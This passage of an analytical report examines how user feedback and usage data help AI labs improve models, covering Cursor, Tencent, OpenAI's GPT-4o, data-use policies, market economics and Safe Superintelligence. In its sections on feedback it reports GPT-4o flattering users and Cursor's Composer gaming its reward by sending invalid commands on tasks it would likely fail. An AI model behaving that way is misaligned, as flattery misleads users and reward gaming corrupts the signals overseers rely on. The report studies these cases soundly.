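Programmers leave a clearer record than people who chat for fun, because they need to end up with code that works. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to improve autocompletion in CodeBuddy, a coding tool from the Chinese company Tencent. When the tool suggests code, the software saves the text before and after the cursor. The programmer may accept the suggestion, change it, or type something else. Once the programmer moves on, the software records the code that is now between those two pieces of text. A language model cuts this down to the piece the programmer needed at that moment, and further checks remove samples with errors, passwords or personal information. The autocompletion model is then trained to produce the finished code straight away.

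More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used the coding tool each day and sent an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The main training set had 50,000 samples, equal to less than 2 percent of one day's requests. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent, and the share of their code that came from the tool rose from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. Users outside the company accepted 37.6 percent of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0 percent for a model trained only on fixed examples.

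These are large gains, but Dong and colleagues report no randomised control group, so some of the improvement may have come from programmers getting used to the tool over the five months. The acceptance rate rose by 39 percent in relative terms, while the tool's share of the code rose by only 9 percent. One possible reason is that the model became better at withholding suggestions, since its training included cases where it should have suggested nothing. More data seemed to help. In a test on Python code, results improved, though unevenly, as the team enlarged the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 samples.

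Cursor trained its own autocompletion model to stay silent more often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

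The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor had over 400 million requests a day to learn from and could release an updated model and collect new data within two hours. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

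Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to code. In each five-hour cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current model, converts users' reactions into rewards, and uses those to adjust the model. It releases the new version if tests show no serious loss of quality. In a trial with live users, Composer's edits survived in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The gains look small compared with Tencent's, but Composer had less left to learn because it had already trained extensively in simulated coding environments.

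### When users reward the wrong behaviour

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. The company concluded that together these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, but did not estimate by how much.

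The update's offline results looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the trial and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear from early use, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

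User feedback helped both to cause GPT-4o's sycophancy and to reveal it. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). People may enjoy one flattering answer and still be worse off after a week of them, which a rating of a single answer cannot show. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

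Meta's experience supports his caution. Its users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, but rarely for a clarifying question, even a useful one. Training directly on such ratings would favour pleasantries and long answers. Meta therefore used its predictions of users' reactions only to help choose answers for the model to imitate, not for reinforcement learning.

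Engagement is also a poor measure of usefulness. Meta's V7 was engaging enough to launch, but it solved only 50.5 percent of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, while the general-purpose model Meta developed it from solved 68.0 percent. For a work tool, more messages can be a bad sign, because someone whose problem is solved has no reason to write again.

Flattery does little to keep an edit in a programmer's code, but a model can still raise its score without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then began sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. At another point, it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the number of edits falling and corrected the reward.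 Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will not tolerate them. This argument depends on users being able to recognise bad work.

### When a model learns from its own failures

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens over many updates when the feedback is unreliable. In the experiments, very small language models did 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted from a few days to a year. In most runs, the model shopped for simulated customers in an online store and earned a score out of 100 for how well its purchases matched their requests.

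With a judge that had access to the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed near that level. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 in a week but fell to 27 by the end of the second. Adding the customer's comments to the model's own judgment did not prevent the decline. Five runs of that kind continued for a year and ended with an average score of 5, lower than where they started.

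Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read only the customer's reaction. An early version counted polite reactions as successes. In three of five runs, customers thanked the model for trying but left without what they wanted, and the model trained on those failures on the first night. The next day its score in those runs was 3 or less, and it never recovered. A stricter judge, which counted only clear verdicts, kept scores in four of five runs between 53 and 60 for two weeks. But customers rarely gave clear approval, so the model got only about two examples a day. By day 60 the scores in those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

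Reading customers' reactions more accurately could not help when the customers were mistaken. In a customer-service test, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking or order, and they sincerely thanked it for failures. As a result, 80 percent of the conversations that the model learned from were failures. The larger of the two models saw its success rate fall from 23 percent to 4 percent over the month. The rate also fell, to 13 percent, when the judge knew the truth, so bad examples were not the only cause. About three quarters of the correct examples concerned airline bookings, and the model became worse at other work.

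In 97 two-week shopping runs, the final score tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the examples the model learned from (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

Simulated customers and tiny models differ greatly from a frontier lab's users and models. The shopping model's gains and losses were almost entirely in whether it could complete a purchase at all. Each night's update also went into use the next morning untested, whereas Meta and Cursor test updates before releasing them. A simple test would have caught the overnight collapses, but it would not catch errors that both the user and the lab fail to recognise. Such errors are a more realistic danger when an agent writes, say, a legal analysis for someone who isn't a lawyer. More users like that would give a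 lab more data without making it better at telling good work from bad.

### Which conversations a lab may use

AI labs are also not allowed to train on much of what people type into their models. The rules are loosest for consumers. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) notes that most major chatbots train on users' conversations by default, though users can opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that the training setting is on for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that switching it off protects only new conversations.

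Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the current system as a choice for users, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that Anthropic may now use the data unless a user turns the setting off. The company keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, or files from connected services unless someone copies them into the conversation. It may still use conversations flagged for safety review to train its systems for detecting misuse.

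Business contracts exclude far more data from training. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business and education plans or from its API, which developers use to build its models into their own products. These customers can choose to share data, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's consumer training terms do not apply to its business, government and education services or to its API, even when customers reach the API through Amazon or Google.

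Some business data reaches the labs anyway, through employees' personal accounts. Wall (2026), in *The great personal data training pipeline*, claims that nearly half of the people who use AI at work use it through personal accounts. Caiioo, which published the article on its website, markets a privacy-focused assistant and so benefits from concern about this problem. A lab that relied on such data would be training on material the employee may have had no right to share.

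Privacy law adds further limits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for each use of personal data, and California gives residents rights over data about them. A lab can delete a stored conversation, but it cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from it. Labs therefore try to take out personal information before training, which is extra work and can remove useful context. What a lab trains on can also depend on where its users are. Wall reports that outside Europe, Google trains on what developers send to the free version of its API, but not the paid version.

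Serving more people therefore does not give a lab proportionally more data to train on. Suppose 80 percent of a lab's requests fall under business contracts, and half of the rest come from consumers who have opted out. The lab can train on 10 percent of its requests. If business use doubles, total use rises by 80 percent, but the lab gets no more training data. Anthropic may be in a similar position, since most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, although businesses' share of revenue can differ widely from their share of requests.

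A lab that has bought too little compute earns most by serving business customers first and limiting free users, but free users supply conversations that it may train on. It can still learn from businesses' complaints, purchases and cancellations without access to their conversations.

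## How much usage data is worth, and what can replace it

A lab without users can still write its own test questions and pay people to judge the answers. But it doesn't see the requests that nobody at the lab would have thought of, or the reactions of people who needed the result. How much the lab loses depends on how soon more usage data stops helping and how well other sources can replace it.

### When more users lead to still more users

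Economists use the term data-enabled learning for improving a product with data from its customers. It can create a loop in which more users provide more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of learning. Across-user learning improves the product for everyone, as when Google Maps uses some drivers' journeys to predict traffic for the rest. Within-user learning improves it only for the person who supplied the data, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits.

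AI labs learn across users when they train on conversations, and within one user when an assistant remembers that person's projects and preferences. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that memory will produce a winner-take-all market. But Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave without making the product any better for new ones. They think a firm is hardest to dislodge when it learns in both ways.

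Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, show how the loop can end in monopoly. Two firms take turns investing in quality, and a firm that wants to raise its quality by x pays

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its market share in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data helps. The second term is zero for a firm that had every customer and largest for a firm that had none. The leader can therefore improve more cheaply, which wins it more customers and makes the next improvement cheaper still.

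In this model, the firms can keep sharing the market only if they start out almost equal in quality. Of the quality gaps at which both firms have customers, the fraction that lets both keep some throughout the next T periods is less than 1/(1 + α/2γ)^(T/2). If α and γ are both one half, that fraction is under 2 percent for 20 periods. Once one firm has the whole market, both nearly stop innovating, because the loser knows the winner can match any improvement at lower cost.

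The result holds only if quality has no upper limit. Otherwise, the leader would eventually reach the limit and the follower would catch up. The market also stops tipping if the firms share their data, since they then face the same costs.

A leader can stay ahead even when usage data ages quickly. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, only the previous period's data counts, but the market still tips because the leader keeps the quality that older data helped it achieve. Fast ageing does help a follower whose rival's main advantage is a large store of old records.

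### How a follower can buy its way back

Hagiu and Wright also let the firms compete on price. A firm with less data can then offer a discount, win customers and learn from them. In each period its product is worth s + f(n) to a customer, where s is the value without any user data and f(n) is what the firm has added by learning from n earlier periods of sales. Let δ be the value today of a dollar received next period. If the firm won every customer from now on, learning would add an average of

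L = (1 − δ) × [f(n) + δf(n + 1) + δ²f(n + 2) + …]

to the product's value, with earlier periods counting for more. The firm with the larger s + L wins.

Suppose learning can add at most $10 per period, the leader has already learned everything it can, and δ is 0.9. A follower starts with no data. If its first period of sales adds $6, the second $3 and the third $1, its L is $8.56, so it can win with a product that is $1.44 better in other respects. If the $10 is instead added evenly over 20 periods, L is $3.95, and the follower's product has to be $6.05 better.

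Steep early returns therefore make a loss of users easier to reverse. Hagiu and Wright also consider products where a firm needs a minimum amount of data before it can learn anything. That minimum would be harder on a lab with no users than on one with few. In either case the follower needs money for the discounts, so a lab that cut its compute and kept the cash is better placed than one that cut because it ran out.

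### Evidence from search engines

Web search provides the best measurements, because search engines record which results people click for each query. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its click records, from 0.1 to 100 percent. Two research assistants and 563 paid online workers then rated results for 493 of the queries without knowing where the results came from.

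Quality for popular queries stopped improving at about 20 percent of the data, while quality for rare queries was much lower and still rising at 100 percent. People typed each rare query about once a week, but together these queries made up 74 percent of the traffic. Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for popular queries, and nearly all the difference came from the rare ones. The experiment may understate the value of data, because a search engine with fewer records would also have had a less well-tuned algorithm.

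Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found smaller benefits at Microsoft's Bing. They followed new queries in Bing's logs and estimated that each doubling of the number of earlier searches for the same query raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point. They calculated that with Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and only on new queries.

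These findings are compatible, because Cliqz was much smaller than Bing. Klein and colleagues' raters placed Bing between Cliqz and Google, and Bing's results for rare queries were clearly better than Cliqz's. A lab that loses half of a large user base is probably in a position like Bing's. A lab that has never released a product has even less usage data than Cliqz had.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether better results attract users. They paid Google users to try Bing and used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's results for some of them. Reversing the results lowered Bing's share by 3.4 percentage points, though the margin of error includes both no effect and a 9-point fall. When they simulated giving Bing all of Google's data, market shares hardly moved, because the data improved Bing only a little and people barely responded to the improvement.

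Klein and colleagues describe another experiment, by Lei, Chen and Sen, in which a smaller Chinese search engine stopped using the market leader's search suggestions. Clicks on its own suggestions fell by 4.6 percent. This is closer to distillation than to a loss of users, because the company had been using the leader's output.

The evidence on whether usage data loses value as it ages is less clear. Chiou and Tucker found no loss of accuracy when search engines kept their logs for a shorter time. Prüfer and Schottmüller reply that the policy made it harder to identify individuals but did not reduce the total amount of click data.

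### Whether AI models follow the same pattern

Requests to AI models vary even more than search queries. Two programmers rarely send the same request with the same code, so nearly all the requests a coding model gets might count as rare. If models learned as Cliqz did, they would keep improving with more users for a very long time.

But a language model can apply what it learned from one request to many others. A search engine learns little from click records about a query that nobody has typed, although it can group similar queries. A language model has already learned something about most subjects from its training text, and a correction to one program may improve its work on another. Tencent's autocompletion model learned from corrections by the company's own programmers. Dong and colleagues found that outside users also accepted more of its suggestions, in every group of programming languages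 they measured. Among Python users, the acceptance rate rose from 25 to 42 percent.

AI customers also respond to quality much more strongly than people who search the web. On OpenRouter, according to Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a lab with 27 percent of the market would gain about 2 percent more revenue share for each hundredth of a unit of capability, and the frontier advances by about one unit a year. These figures make it possible to estimate how much the loop would magnify a loss of users. Suppose that doubling a lab's users improves its model by as much as m months of frontier progress. A small initial loss of users then grows to about

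initial loss / (1 − m/4)

If m is 1, a lab that loses 10 percent of its users for some other reason loses about 13 percent in total. If m is 2, it loses about 19 percent. If m is 4 or more, the loss keeps growing and the market tips. A doubling of users seems unlikely to yield four months of progress, given how little Cursor's agent gained from live feedback after its earlier training. The loop therefore probably makes a loss of users worse, but not fatal. This calculation assumes that users and revenue move together, and OpenRouter's buyers switch more easily than most.

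A lab doesn't always receive data from the people who use its models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how usage feedback helps the deployer, a company that builds its own product on a lab's model. Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers and sees how programmers react to each. A lab that sells mainly through such companies may have many users and still learn little from them.

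### What a tenth of the users would mean

Researchers often describe diminishing returns with a power law. If N is the number of useful interactions, the error that usage data can reduce is proportional to N^(−b). The table shows how much that error would grow if a lab had fewer users. The two values of b are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that useful interactions fall in proportion to the number of users.

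| Users remaining | Error if b = 0.1 | Error if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 7% more | 23% more |
| A tenth | 26% more | About twice as much |
| A hundredth | 58% more | About four times as much |

With the smaller exponent, a lab can lose most of its users without its error rising much, but halving that error would take about 1,000 times as much data, compared with about ten times as much with the larger exponent.

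The loss could be smaller than the table suggests, because labs discard most of what they collect. Tencent used so few of its programmers' requests that even with a tenth of the users, it might have filled its main training set within a few days. A lab with fewer users mostly loses repeated examples of common requests, which it can do without. But it also sees fewer rare requests, and the search evidence suggests that each example of those still helps.

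### Staff and paid experts

A lab's own employees are a good substitute for outside programmers. They use the models for real work, notice bad results, and can explain in detail what went wrong. The lab can also see their whole sessions without the limits that business contracts impose. If 2,000 employees used an autocompletion tool as often as Tencent's programmers did, they would send about 546,000 requests a day. The lab has to supply the computing for this, but it would supply much of it anyway because its researchers need the models.

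Employees are poor substitutes for most other customers. They know how to phrase a request, they tend to speak English, and few run a hospital ward or prepare a small company's accounts. Even so, Meta made large gains with internal testers before its launch.

Paid experts can supply some of the missing knowledge. Their judgments are sometimes better than users' own, as when a lawyer spots a mistake in a legal analysis that would have satisfied the client. If, for illustration, an expert earns $80 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each example, 50,000 examples cost $1 million and 10 million cost $200 million. Even the larger sum is small beside Anthropic's compute bill of close to $40 billion a year, so finding enough experts could be harder than paying them.

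Experts usually work on assigned tasks. Dong and colleagues argue that the data they produce is limited by what they know, while users bring problems that never appear in published text, such as those involving a company's own software and rules. Users also have to live with the result, so they have a reason to correct mistakes that a paid reviewer might let pass.

### Simulated users and practice tasks

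A lab can simulate usage by having one language model play the customer and another play the assistant. It can run millions of these conversations before release, including dangerous ones that it would not want to try on real people. The main cost is inference, so this is harder for a lab that has just cut its compute. A simulated customer is also only as realistic as the model that plays it, and its requests will tend to be ones that its designers expected.

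Practice tasks with automatic scoring don't require a customer's opinion. For example, the lab might give the model a broken program and tests that pass only once the program works. Reinforcement learning on such tasks has greatly improved models' reasoning, and the score doesn't depend on whether the answer is flattering. Building the tasks takes skilled labour, and running many attempts takes compute. Dong and colleagues note that a score shows which attempts were better but not how to correct a mistake, which a user's edit does show. Tests are also a poor measure of whether an explanation was clear or whether the user wanted something else.

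In a rough comparison of recent results, Tencent gained much more from real use than Cursor did with Composer, which had already practised in simulated coding environments. This suggests that real use adds less once a model has trained on good practice tasks. However, the two companies measured different products in different ways, and neither experiment compared equal amounts of real and simulated feedback.

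*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a larger gain from training on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Adding this data raised a model's performance on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112 percent in relative terms. The paper concludes that such training fits a model to the Arena and does not necessarily make it better in general. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain was measured on a fixed benchmark, not on the Arena itself. For both reasons, the 112 percent is a poor estimate of what real users are worth to a lab, but it does show how much a model gains from training on the kind of request it will later receive.

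### Bought data and small releases

A lab can also buy data from other companies. OpenAI, for example, has an agreement with Reddit. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025) argues that developers can get what they need from open sources or data markets, so a lack of data does not keep new firms out of generative AI.

That argument is stronger for the text used in early training than for feedback on a lab's own model. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power increasingly comes more from controlling how future data is generated than from owning a large collection of existing data. An example in Hagiu and Wright's article supports this. The start-up x.ai built an AI agent that arranged meetings by email. When asked whether Google's large store of emails and calendars threatened the business, its founder replied that Google had no useful data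 for the task, because its records contained no examples of people negotiating with an AI agent. A lab that buys old conversations has a similar problem, because those conversations don't show how people would react to its new model.

The possibility of hiring experts limits what a partner can charge for its data. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a publisher and an AI company that compete for the same users. In one example, the AI company could replace all the publisher's data with experts' work for 32 percent of the revenue it would earn from having every user. The publisher's best choice is to share 68 percent of its data and pay the AI company to take it. Otherwise the AI company would buy everything from experts, and the publisher would lose all its users. The example assumes that experts can reproduce the publisher's data perfectly,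 which is much less plausible for records of how thousands of people use a product.

Releasing a model to a small group lets a lab see how real users react to its own model. If it doesn't have enough volunteers, it can pay people. Allcott and colleagues offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent switched. At that price, 100,000 participants would cost a lab $1 million plus the cost of inference. But persuading a company to move its work to a new model would cost far more. A lab can also test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, as Meta did with 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

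A small trial is enough to reveal common faults, but it will miss most rare ones. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a trial with 10,000 conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of producing it. The lab would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance, and someone would still have to notice the fault. Small trials also tend to be short, so they can miss harm that builds up over weeks, and their participants may differ from later users.

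### Which losses a lab can recover

Training data is one of the easier things to recover, partly because old data loses value. Suppose usage data loses half its value every three months and a lab has no users for a year. Its stock of data is then worth one sixteenth of what it was. By the power law above, the error that usage data can reduce is 32 percent higher if b is 0.1, and 2.3 times as high if b is 0.3. If the lab then regains all its users at once, its stock is back to 94 percent of its former value after another year, and the extra error is less than 2 percent with either exponent. If data kept its value for longer, the stock would shrink less during the year without users but take longer to rebuild.

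Users may return quickly if the lab offers a better model. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that customers on OpenRouter adopted improved models within a few weeks, and that many applications used several models at once. A lab can regain a place in such an application without persuading anyone to give up a rival's product. But OpenRouter does not cover consumer apps such as ChatGPT, where habit probably matters more. In the search experiment, people who accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days could switch back whenever they liked, and 46 percent were still using it two months later. Many said they preferred it, and about as many said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Consumers who leave a lab for a rival may likewise stay because they forget to switch back or don't bother.

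Personal and company-specific knowledge is harder to regain. While a customer is away, a rival's assistant learns that customer's preferences, and the returning lab would have to learn them from the beginning. A company that has adapted its tests and tools to one family of models also has to redo part of that work to switch to another. Published settings and conversion tools can reduce this work, and a customer might be able to export an assistant's memory.

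Some losses are permanent. A lab can't recover the revenue it would have earned in the meantime, use knowledge from deployment in a model it has already finished training, or undo harm from a fault that wider use would have exposed earlier. A lab that goes from no users to millions in one release would discover its model's rare faults at the same time as the people they affect.

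## Developing without a product: Safe Superintelligence and the argument over early release

Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, is the clearest case of a lab that stayed out of the product race. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab because it intends to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without selling weaker models along the way. It has given up customers, revenue and usage data, but in its founding statement it still promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so that it can "scale in peace".

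### Sutskever's case for staying out of the market

In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published in November 2025, Patel asked why a lab would build a superintelligence directly when OpenAI and Anthropic release weaker models that the public can get used to. Sutskever replied that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them into difficult trade-offs. He said a lab outside the market can concentrate on research and come out when it is ready. He gave no examples of these trade-offs, but two plausible ones are OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o despite testers' doubts and Anthropic's division of scarce chips between researchers and customers.

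Sutskever also argued that rivals have less money for research than their fundraising suggests. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, much less than the leading labs, but he said a lot of their compute goes to inference. A company with a product also needs many engineers and salespeople, and its researchers spend part of their time on product features. He said the difference in research budgets is much smaller once these expenses are subtracted. The evidence supports him only in part, since research and development still took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025.

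Third, he argued that a lab can test a new idea without the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he helped create, ran on two graphics chips. The experiments that produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used no more than 64 chips from 2017, which he thought might equal about two current ones. In his account, AI had an age of research until 2020 and then an age of scaling, when every company used the same method at a larger scale and the field ended up with more companies than ideas.

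Sutskever expected existing methods to improve for some time and then "peter out", because models generalise much worse than people. A model that has practised on every known programming-contest problem may still lack judgment about ordinary software. If he is right, a lab mainly needs a better idea about generalisation, and its rivals gain little from their extra chips. A year later, existing methods had not petered out, and models could complete increasingly long tasks.

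Patel asked how SSI would recognise a good idea. The transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute, so a lab with 50 ideas might not know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever thought SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that an idea was good. If a small trial costs $10 million and a large one $500 million, SSI could use $3 billion to test all 50 ideas on a small scale and the best five on a large scale, with nothing left for salaries. That is enough if the small trials reliably put the right idea among the top five, but not if the idea looks good only in a large trial. Sutskever accepted that more compute helps a lab build the best possible system, especially when all labs use similar methods.

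### Three billion dollars against five or six billion a year

Patel then cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments. This figure excluded inference, so Sutskever's earlier point about the cost of serving customers did not apply to it. At that rate, all the money SSI had raised would have paid for six or seven months of OpenAI's experiments.

Sutskever replied that the result depends on how a lab spends the money. He said the other labs have more lines of work and more kinds of data, such as images and sound, so their research compute becomes "fragmented".

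This is plausible for a single line of research. If SSI spent its $3 billion on compute over three years, it would have $1 billion a year, about as much as each programme at OpenAI would get if there were five or six of equal size. A lab that is also developing image models, voice models and coding agents may well spend less than that on a new way of learning.

But OpenAI's programmes can share models, software and results, and the company can move chips to whichever one looks most promising, whereas SSI has no other programmes to take chips from. By Gan's square-root rule, a lab with a fifth of its rival's research compute progresses at 45 percent of the rival's pace, so SSI would also be much slower if both labs pursued the same idea. SSI therefore benefits from fragmentation only while it works on something that its rivals neglect. Sutskever told Patel that SSI has a different technical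 approach, but he would not describe his ideas about generalisation, so outsiders cannot judge how different it is.

### What Sutskever conceded

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe". He gave two reasons the plan might change, one of which was that the work could take a long time. He forecast 5 to 20 years until an AI could learn as well as a person. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would reveal itself.

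The other reason was that people need to see powerful AI. Reading an essay about what AI will do has much less effect than watching an AI do it, and Sutskever thinks that even most people who work on AI can't imagine what is coming. He predicted that once AI feels powerful, companies will become far more careful about safety, and governments and the public will want to act. A lab that keeps its best model secret delays this reaction. Sutskever said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans.

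He also said that any plan, even a straight shot, would include a gradual release, and that labs differ only in what they release first. He compared his own first release to a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error.

SSI has therefore only postponed learning from usage, and it may eventually depend on usage more than its rivals do. Current models already have most of their skills when they are released, and usage data helps to refine them, whereas Sutskever's model would learn its occupation by doing the work. Today's labs have had years to practise collecting feedback, filtering it and noticing when it misleads. SSI would have to learn this with a far more powerful model. Kongsilp's shopping models show how badly learning from usage can go when the feedback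 is unreliable.

SSI could also lose customers by starting late. Sutskever expects companies to specialise because, once one has put a lot of compute and experience into excelling at litigation, for example, others won't want to repeat the effort. By that reasoning, a late entrant might find the most valuable specialities already taken. Patel suggested a worse outcome for latecomers, in which the first lab with such a learner puts a copy into every job and combines what the copies learn. Sutskever called this a valid argument but doubted it would happen.

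A lab with an unusual method has another reason to wait, although Sutskever did not present it as part of his case. He said that a release would show competitors that something different was possible, though not how the new system worked, and they would then try to figure that out.

### What SSI has raised, bought and released

SSI's *Updates* (2025) reports that the company raised its first $1 billion from investors in September 2024. Google's parent, Alphabet, and the chip company Nvidia invested in April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. That summer Meta tried to buy SSI, but Sutskever refused. Gross, SSI's chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever replaced him. In July 2025 Sutskever told staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

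A year later SSI arranged to get much more compute. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had made a "substantial" investment in SSI, and that its new Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. NVIDIA did not disclose the sum, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that put it at $5 billion.

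SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion, and estimates go as high as roughly $8 billion. The article also gives a valuation of $32 billion, but this may be out of date because Sutskever mentioned the same figure for a funding round before Gross left.

Sutskever explained the deal by saying SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". This fits his view that a lab can find ideas with modest compute and needs more only to turn them into the best system. Staying out of the market therefore let SSI wait until it had results to show an investor, but it still needed a large amount of compute. Nvidia says it invested after gaining rare access to SSI's research. That is some evidence that the research is promising, although Nvidia also gains a customer. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil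 revolutionary language model* (2026) expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found no model, product, paper or public demonstration from SSI in the 29 months to 14 November 2026, and estimated a 5 percent chance of one before the end of the year. In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said that a first model was days away, but none appeared. Globes reported speculation, which SSI has not confirmed, that the model could update itself while reading a document. This would fit Sutskever's description of a system that keeps learning.

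SSI has also not announced any change of strategy since Sutskever spoke of releasing AI incrementally. The July announcement still described a straight-shot lab with "one goal and one product". By August SSI had more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. A lab without customers avoids their demands but depends more on its investors, and by then some of SSI's investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

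How long SSI can operate without a product depends on how much compute it uses. If it still had all of its $8 billion and spread it over five years, the short end of Sutskever's forecast, it would have $1.6 billion a year. At Amodei's prices, that pays for 0.11 to 0.16 gigawatts, a small fraction of the 5 gigawatts forecast for Anthropic in 2027. Over 20 years, SSI would have $400 million a year. OpenAI burns $8 billion in about two months. SSI can afford a long search for ideas, but it would need much more money to match the leading labs' training runs.

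### Earlier labs that left the frontier

Inflection, founded in 2022, shows what can happen when a small lab gives up on matching its larger rivals. It built a friendly chatbot called Pi and raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. By March 2024 Pi had about a million daily users, but Inflection had no business that could pay for much larger models. Microsoft then hired two of the three founders and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's technology. The remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses.

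Adept, also founded in 2022, was developing agents that could operate office software. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team and licensed its technology. Adept said that under its original plan it would have had to put a lot of effort into raising money for its own models.

Inflection's prospect of revenue disappeared while its staff and technology were still valuable to a company with more compute. The founders lost their independence and had to continue their work for that company, which had products to sell. SSI could end the same way if its investors lose patience, and Meta's offer shows that SSI had at least one willing buyer in 2025. It could offer a buyer researchers, ideas and access to chips, but no users or usage data.

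### Finding dangers through use

Patel also argued for early release on safety grounds. He could not think of another field of engineering where people had made a product safer mainly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux, a widely used operating system, are much harder to find. He thought this was mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He also expected some of the harm from a superintelligence to depend on how people use it, which is hard to predict. Gradual access would give everyone more time to prepare.

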